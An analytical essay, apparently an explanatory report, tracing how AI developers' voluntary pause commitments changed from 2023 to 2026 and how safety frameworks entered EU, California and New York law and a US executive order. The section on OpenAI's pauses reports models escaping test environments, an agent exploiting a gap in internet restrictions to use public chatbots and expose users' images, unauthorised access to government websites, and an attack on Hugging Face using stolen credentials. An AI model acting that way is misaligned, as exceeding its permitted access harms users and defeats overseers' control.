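Nine months before Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, it dropped a much broader promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. OpenAI and Google had loosened promises of their own the year before. Yet in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training, which critics of voluntary policies had thought unlikely. It is unclear whether the promises contributed to these delays.

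### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build models faster than it could make them safe. Scaling meant any broad increase in a model's abilities, whether from more computing power or better algorithms, so the promise covered training as well as release. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British proposals, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

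The pause depended on a schedule of tests. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute quadrupled, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that the same performance would have required without better training techniques. Anthropic aimed for the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided a warning at one test would therefore reach at most about two thirds of the dangerous level by the next test.

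If a warning came before the security measures for that level were ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the model. If the danger was real, it would resume only after putting those measures in place and defining the next level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

In 2023 Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules because of competition only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In a footnote it rejected the more ordinary argument that other companies' dangerous models would make its own acceptable.

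The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The main changes were to testing. Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and that some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These were small lapses, and publishing them made the company easier to hold to account.

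Two changes in the spring of 2025 are harder to assess, because they came just before Anthropic first needed its level 3 safeguards. On 31 March it dropped its promise to define the tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model. On 14 May it decided that level 3 security need not protect against employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards.

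Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in distinct levels, and that the main biological danger came from many users getting around the safeguards rather than from one employee stealing the model. Both arguments are plausible, but when a company changes a requirement eight days before the deadline for meeting it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company understood the risk better or was going to miss the deadline.

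By then Anthropic had also given itself more room to respond to competitors. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic still promised to pause a training run if the new model became as capable as one that needed level 3 security and that security was not yet in place.

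### What version 3 did to the promise

The third version took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research institute GovAI, called it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic posts marked-up comparisons for most of its recent revisions but lists none for this one, which it describes as a comprehensive rewrite, so readers have to compare the texts themselves.

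Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the company's promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fall short. It divides the old requirements into steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of other companies, such as keeping its level 3 protections, and steps the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk low. Anthropic writes of the second group that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

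An appendix keeps a promise to delay in two situations. Both concern only "highly capable" models, which can dramatically speed up AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
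- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if even one competitor is close behind and careless. In assurance-game terms, Anthropic promises to pace if its rivals pace, but no longer promises to pace alone against a rival that races. A conditional promise like this can support mutual restraint, because careful rivals can expect Anthropic not to exploit their caution. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about every rival's safeguards, which companies rarely let competitors see.

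The rewrite also added requirements that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and set public safety goals, though the company says these goals are not hard commitments. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers highly capable models and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

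Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had described the policy in those terms more than a dozen times.

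The texts partly support both. From the start, Anthropic could revise the policy with its board's approval. But the 2023 exception covered an emergency on the scale of a reckless rogue state, and in the footnote about other companies' models, Anthropic rejected much of the reasoning it later adopted. There were good grounds for reading the first version as a firm promise, but much weaker grounds for reading the policy that way by May 2025.

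In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that the old policy had perverse effects that could have grown as models improved, and that neither version could keep risks low on a voluntary basis. He did not regard the new version as a regrettable necessity. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers still think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. A weaker promise can also become a precedent, because other companies can cite Anthropic when they decline to promise more.

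The timing suggests that the old thresholds were becoming demanding. On 10 February Anthropic had said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of them, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. The new version took effect on the day staff began using an early Mythos Preview widely. But there is no public evidence that the old policy would have stopped Mythos Preview. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed case about the model's misalignment risks, but not necessarily to pause, and it was already publishing similar reports.

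### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when its policy did not require it. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases its promises do not cover. This wording is not a commitment, though critics can quote it.

The July version also redefined "highly capable", which changed when the promises to delay apply. A model now qualifies if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

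Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. At double speed, the improvement would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic does not count it as doubling if AI does much of the research but something else slows progress, so that the overall pace stays the same.

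That is a reasonable way to define runaway acceleration. It also means Claude could lead far more of Anthropic's research than the 26 percent it led in August without triggering a promise to delay, as long as it could not replace the whole research staff.

| Version | When Anthropic promised to stop or delay training | How competition affected the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model neared a danger level before security and other containment measures were ready | Exception only for an extreme emergency |
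| 2.2, May 2025 | A model in training matched one that needed security not yet in place | Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival lacked equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A highly capable model lacked a strong safety case or matching precautions | The promise applied only if Anthropic had a clear lead or all relevant rivals were careful |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, with a new definition of highly capable | As in 3.0, but Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases |

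### OpenAI's exception and Google's weapons pledge

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

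OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected system would raise the danger whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's safeguards could achieve less. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, accused it of quietly reducing its commitments, pointing out that the same revision also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models. The exception lets OpenAI lower its safeguards towards a careless rival's standard, but not all the way to it. Anthropic's version 2.2 had no such limit, though OpenAI's limit still falls as the rival's standard does.

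In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both pledges in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and the Google executive James Manyika cited global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Human Rights Watch said the reversal showed why voluntary principles were no substitute for law.

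The weapons pledge probably had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a large Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway. It dropped the pledge after almost seven years, when military AI had become a much larger market.

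All three companies pointed to competitors when they loosened their promises, as the sceptical view predicts companies will do when promises become burdensome. But these revisions don't show that a company would never slow down, and the events of 2026 are a better test of that.

### OpenAI's pauses after models escaped

Pluralsight's *What's missing from Pacing the Frontier, the open letter about AI development* describes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as involving thousands of actions across short-lived virtual machines, stolen credentials, and a control system that kept moving between public services. Days later, OpenAI, which had been testing a model's hacking ability with the guardrails turned off, linked the attack to its own systems.

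OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety by 18 August, when Heath reported the pause in frontier training. OpenAI later described a pause in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that this pause affected OpenAI's most powerful models and followed an internal model's unauthorised access to the internet. The two reports may describe separate pauses or parts of a longer one.

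The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, also reports that OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models, and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In one incident before the pause, an agent doing a search task during training found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used public chatbot services, which exposed users' images. Other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites.

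These pauses are clear evidence that a leading developer will sometimes interrupt frontier training, but much weaker evidence that precedents made it do so. The models were causing harm during training and testing, so OpenAI had an immediate reason to stop both, regardless of what any framework required. It is also hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up by pausing, since TechCrunch was still asking the company at the end of November whether the pause had ended.

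### OpenAI promises to match Anthropic's evaluators

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. It would give them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found.

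OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded within about a day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only that "Dario is right".

OpenAI partly followed through in mid-November, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company, each within an agreed scope. The four groups can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Anthropic can also require narrow redactions.

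This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company following another's precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named Anthropic as the company whose practice he was adopting, and OpenAI signed agreements about two months later. But Altman also said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks, so it might have admitted outside assessors anyway. Anthropic's example probably had more influence on how and when OpenAI accepted more scrutiny than on whether it did. The precedent concerns oversight, so it did not by itself slow training.

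Slowing down together is legally harder than slowing down alone. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver of competition law so that rival developers could discuss safety. Constantin notes that the EU abolished such individual exemptions in 2004. Without legal protection, a company that wants its rivals to slow down may have to act first and hope they follow, which makes public precedents more important.

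### Anthropic's four delays

On 30 November Amodei described four restrictions at Anthropic, which press reports often merged. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated the six weeks as a delay to one model's public release and to its use by employees. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic pushed back training, but the article's headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also described a pause on release. The release hold described in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) is a separate measure.

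| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 or later | To protect the weights better and improve alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | During further testing | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
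| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | To take a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself |

Two of these restrictions were already in effect or had ended when Amodei announced them. He wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused" general releases, which delayed some launches, and that it had limited internal use of one model while testing continued.

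Only the release hold is a deployment rule in the ordinary sense. It extends a practice Anthropic began with Opus 4, when it put classifiers between users and the model. The other three affect development directly. The 14-day wait is the weakest of them, and is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for significantly more powerful models. Staff can presumably use older models for the same research during those two weeks, so they lose only the new model's advantage over the older ones.

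Nolan reports that Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These moves may matter more than the six-week delay. A company can make up a short delay by training faster afterwards, but that is harder with fewer experienced people on those teams.

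### OpenAI's reply and the other developers

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later the same day. They proposed a limit on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and the industry would raise that limit as its confidence in safety methods grew. As models crossed capability thresholds, companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. They argued that shared standards would stop more careful companies from falling behind.

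They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for the thresholds. Lower is better, and a model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what models gain from reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's figures came from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

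According to 凤凰网, the essay neither explained how anyone would enforce the limits nor mentioned a role for government. OpenAI supported the general aim and cited its September pause as proof that it was serious. This response falls well short of Anthropic's delay, especially compared with Altman's specific promise about evaluators in September.

It is too early to judge how other developers will respond. By 5 December they had had five days to do so, and a company can postpone a training run without announcing it. Developers were already finding it difficult to agree on how to slow down in October, when Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree on one proposal.

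### What caused the delays

The summer's security incidents are the most likely cause of OpenAI's pauses. The pauses followed the incidents closely, OpenAI linked the two, and stopping removed the immediate danger. The evidence is less direct for Anthropic. Amodei denied that any one incident caused the delay and, Ortutay reports, said its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". But Anthropic's models were among those that had escaped test environments that summer. A series of incidents could have changed the company's view of what was safe, even if no single incident triggered the decision.

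There was also a rumour in the days before the announcement that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had found cryptographic weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The discovery could have made Anthropic more careful about releasing models or securing their weights, but nobody has shown that it caused the training delay.

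Employees may have contributed too. An open letter that summer, *Pacing the Frontier*, gathered 1,224 signatures from staff at frontier developers. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter noted that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Companies compete hard for these employees, so pressure from them fits Amodei's account of how good practice spreads. But employees can also demand caution without a precedent, because they are worried about what their own models do.

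Expected regulation plausibly influenced Anthropic. It made its announcement less than a month after an election in which, according to Johnson, voters turned against AI and Silicon Valley's influence. House Democrats had said that AI regulation would be a top priority, and Amodei described Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following the legislation he was proposing. A company that expects a law may comply early to show that its preferred version works. But it could also train as much as possible before the law takes effect, so expected regulation alone does not explain why Anthropic chose to wait.

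Commercial convenience may also have motivated the delay. Anthropic announced it 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had just raised $81 billion and could easily afford to wait. It also had a reputation to repair. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

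The other measures fit this explanation less well. Holding back releases reduces sales, limiting internal use slows research, and moving more than 100 people off model-building teams is a serious disadvantage in a close race. Mowshowitz, one of the company's more persistent critics, accepts that it sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term.

Precedent explains less about the training delays than about the evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have matched each other's pauses. They stopped months apart and gave different reasons, and OpenAI described its September pause in an essay it published after Amodei's. The August pause was already public and may have made a delay look less risky to Anthropic, but Amodei did not present his decision as a response to it.

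Anthropic also did not appear to be keeping a promise. In February it had given up its general commitment to pause, and in November Amodei presented the delay as a choice. The old commitment may still have had an influence, because it had led the company to plan for pauses and get its staff used to the idea. Anthropic credits the policy with forcing it to do safety work that commercial priorities might otherwise have displaced. If that is right, a promise can affect a company even after the company formally drops it, but outsiders cannot separate this effect from the influence of the convictions held by the people who wrote the promise.

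The next evidence should come in January. Amodei said that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. An extension would be a bigger sacrifice than the original six weeks and harder to explain as a bid for good publicity. If training starts on time, the company may have met its standard, or it may have decided not to wait any longer. Its embedded evaluators are the outsiders best placed to find out which.

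## How company safety practices entered law

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, and nobody outside the company could stop it from doing so. Legislators could have removed that choice by writing the promise into law, but they had not. They did write much of the rest of company practice into law. The clearest case is the frontier safety framework, which went from one company's website to a state statute in two years.

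### The Seoul commitments

By May 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a framework. That month the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI were among them. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

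The text follows the design those three developers already used. A signatory sets thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, explains how it will stay below them, and describes what it will do if it cannot. In the extreme case, signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The pledge therefore covered training as well as release, and it extended a promise much like Anthropic's to companies that had never made one. But each company chose its own thresholds and could leave out commercially sensitive details.

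Some of the twenty eventual signatories seem to have missed the deadline, and no government penalised them. METR counted only twelve frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not mention safety frameworks. It leaves the details to a code of practice, which it says should take international approaches into account.

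Independent experts drafted the code over about ten months, with comments from roughly 1,000 participants, including the developers. The final version came out on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter calls for a "Safety and Security Framework" with the same basic parts as the Seoul one: risk thresholds, safeguards for each, and a process for deciding whether to proceed.

The code is stricter in several ways than what the companies had promised in Seoul. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, review the framework at least once a year, and in most cases let independent evaluators test the model. It may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. The company still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, but a regulator can now question them. The code is weaker on publication, because companies have to publish only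 a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must show some other way that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could impose fines from 2 August 2026.

### California's SB 53

California reached a similar framework by a different route. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a means of shutting a model down before they began training it. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their final report in June 2025 emphasized transparency and reporting. According to MultiState's *California's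 New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, then amended his new bill, SB 53, to include the report's findings.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The summary of the California Legislature's *SB 53* says these developers must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The binding text also requires them to "comply with" it, which makes a company's own promises enforceable.

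The best direct evidence that a voluntary practice became law comes from statements by the lawmakers and Anthropic. In the law's findings, the lawmakers wrote that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of these developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, writing that it would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier developers already did.

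SB 53 also requires more than some frameworks contained. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. It must send the state regular summaries of its assessments of that internal risk. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), developers must also update the framework every year and protect whistleblowers.

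An August 2025 draft required annual audits by independent third parties, according to LegiPlex's *Artificial intelligence models*. The final law dropped this requirement, and developers only have to describe how they use outside evaluators, if they do.

A developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore binds a company only to its current framework. Anthropic complied by publishing a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* and kept its scaling policy voluntary. SB 53 did not prevent the company from rewriting the scaling policy two months after the law took effect.

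Even so, because SB 53 uses the words "comply with," critics can now accuse a developer of breaking the law when it departs from its own framework. In early 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required, a complaint that two years earlier could have damaged only OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI denied the violation and disputed the group's reading of the framework.

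### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill. The act used its own term, a "safety and security protocol", and prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it in December on the condition that the legislature change it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her solution was to align it with California's law.

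Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that substantially changed New York's RAISE Act. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* reports that a "Frontier AI Framework" replaced the safety protocol, so New York now uses California's term. The amendments also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that they replaced a threshold based on the cost of computing with one of $500 million in revenue, and lowered the penalties. The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

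New York's RAISE Act kept a requirement that developers report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for all but the most urgent. Unlike California, New York also gives the state's financial regulator broad authority to make and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, so the requirements can grow without a new law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has had to comply with it yet.

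### What lawmakers copied and what they left out

| Text | The framework | When the developer must stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Published by choice | "Pause the scaling" when safeguards fall behind |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Promise to publish one | "Not to develop or deploy" if risks stay above the thresholds |
| EU code, 2025 | Full text to the regulator, summary to the public where needed | Continue only if the company finds the risks acceptable |
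| SB 53, 2025 | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish | No duty to stop beyond what the framework promises |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Much the same as California | No duty to stop, after the ban on risky releases went |

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States copied the companies' safety framework and its structure, and made it stricter by adding regulators, deadlines and penalties. The two American states left out the commitment that would have restricted developers most, which was to halt development. A developer whose framework contains no condition for halting can continue without breaking either state's law. Four of the twelve frameworks that METR compared had no such condition.

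The laws reach further upstream than most earlier precedents, however:

| Law | Training | Internal deployment | Largest penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, for models meant for the EU market | Only partly | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Through the framework | Yes, in the framework and reports to the state | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
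| RAISE Act | Through the framework | Yes, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes SB 53 as focusing primarily on how developers build frontier models, in contrast to Colorado's AI law, which covers high-risk uses of AI. Davis Polk, another law firm, similarly describes New York's frameworks as covering development. Neither the California nor the New York law limits training, but both require a developer to explain how it handles the risks of training and internal use, and then to do what it has explained.

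The European Commission considers that a model's life begins with its main pre-training run, so duties under the EU's AI Act can apply long before release. The Act is weaker on models that never reach European customers. Its recitals exempt a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. An American developer that kept its best model for its own research would probably have very few duties under the Act.

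The EU's penalties are also much larger. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could face an EU fine of $300 million. In California, a single violation would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.01 percent of its revenue, which is too little to make it delay a valuable model. Such a company would worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity. The class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is some evidence of this. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the plaintiffs rely mainly on California's computer crime law, but they also cite SB 53 to argue that the system's autonomy is no excuse.

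### The June 2026 order

Testing before release has been slower to enter law in the United States, where it is still voluntary at the federal level. Skadden sees President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 as a continuation of the 2023 White House commitments, though the order criticises the previous administration's policy. The main change is in focus, from a broad list of risks to hacking and national security.

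PBS reports that Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft of the order on 21 May because he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls that draft nearly identical to the final text. The most important change for developers was that the period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, although some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

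The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a sequence:

- Agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability.
- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about a model while it is still under development.
- The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
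- The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model next.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in a very similar way two months earlier. The order does not name Anthropic as the inspiration, but it turned restricted release from one company's decision into a procedure the government offers to every developer.

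It does not cover training. A developer can ask for an early opinion, but that opinion has no effect until the model is ready for release outside the company. The order also rules out compulsory licences for both development and release.

When the agencies finished the testing framework in August, a White House official said talks on the next steps were under way, Stanciuc reported. Because the framework is unpublished and the tests are classified, outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests are or whether any developer has changed a model to do better on them.

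### One accord with two names

Reports used two names for the document that six companies signed on 29 September. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the document's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Duball also uses that name. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

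The "Joint Commitment" and the "Accord" are almost certainly the same document. The date, the six companies and the individual signatories match, and the descriptions of the four layers agree closely. "Joint Commitment" seems to be the heading on the text, and "Accord" the name under which Trump published it. Mascellino gives its length as two pages and Basu as one because Mascellino included a page of signatures.

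The four layers are internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors who receive everyone's reports. The controls have to monitor a model's abilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and make sure that it does not hack other systems. By covering training, the accord goes further than the June order, which concerns only models about to be released. But it contains no threshold at which a developer must stop and no penalty. Mascellino links the wording on hacking to summer incidents that three signatories had disclosed, so these accidents shaped the accord at least as much as earlier precedents did.

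The signatories disagreed about the accord's purpose. According to its text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called the accord a start, whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility, with no further action needed. Duball describes it as a stopgap, since Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress had reached an impasse. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path to an industry standard for self-regulation.

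### How voluntary the review is

Lennett put "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the June order, and there are good reasons to doubt that participation is fully voluntary. Skadden found no penalty for developers that stay out, but warned that they might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners. This puts commercial pressure on developers to comply. The strength of that pressure depends on how much a developer sells to the government, and nobody has published an estimate.

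Officials' later actions are stronger evidence. Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to license models, the government used other powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to two of its models. A developer deciding whether to cooperate with a review would be unlikely to ignore that example. Similarly, the accord had no deadline when the companies signed it, but a White House body later set one for hiring outside auditors.

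The pressure also has limits. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which is the federal agency best placed to hold a company to a voluntary promise because it takes action against companies that mislead customers about their own practices.

### Bills before Congress

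Several proposals would turn these arrangements into federal law. In June, a bipartisan discussion draft proposed a national framework that would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which safety advocates generally treat as the main bill.

Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious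 injury to more than 50 people. Outside evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence, and the developer could pay them.

The $1 billion and 50-person figures come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a developer must write about in its framework. Anthropic's draft uses the same figures to limit when the government may act. A high threshold does little harm in a disclosure rule, but in a limit on government action it could become a barrier to stopping a dangerous model.

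Critics attacked the draft within days. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act achieved. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, and Amodei later asked instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed. If Congress also adopted his proposed 60 to 90 day wait, the law would govern internal deployment directly, which none of the laws in force does.

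In December Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft had agreed to voluntary testing seven months earlier. It wants governments to build on standards and practices "already emerging across industry" but keep the authority to decide what those standards require. It also proposes limits on AI research that AI systems conduct on their own, with stronger safeguards as the systems become more autonomous. Legislation would let governments respond in steps, starting with requests for information and ending, if necessary, with restrictions on access to computing power.

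Microsoft's support is partly self-interested, because a testing rule for models that define the frontier would apply mainly to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, at least for now. But Microsoft is still a large company asking for a binding version of a precedent it helped to set, as Christiano and Karnofsky hoped companies would.

### Whether early practice opened the way to law or weakened it

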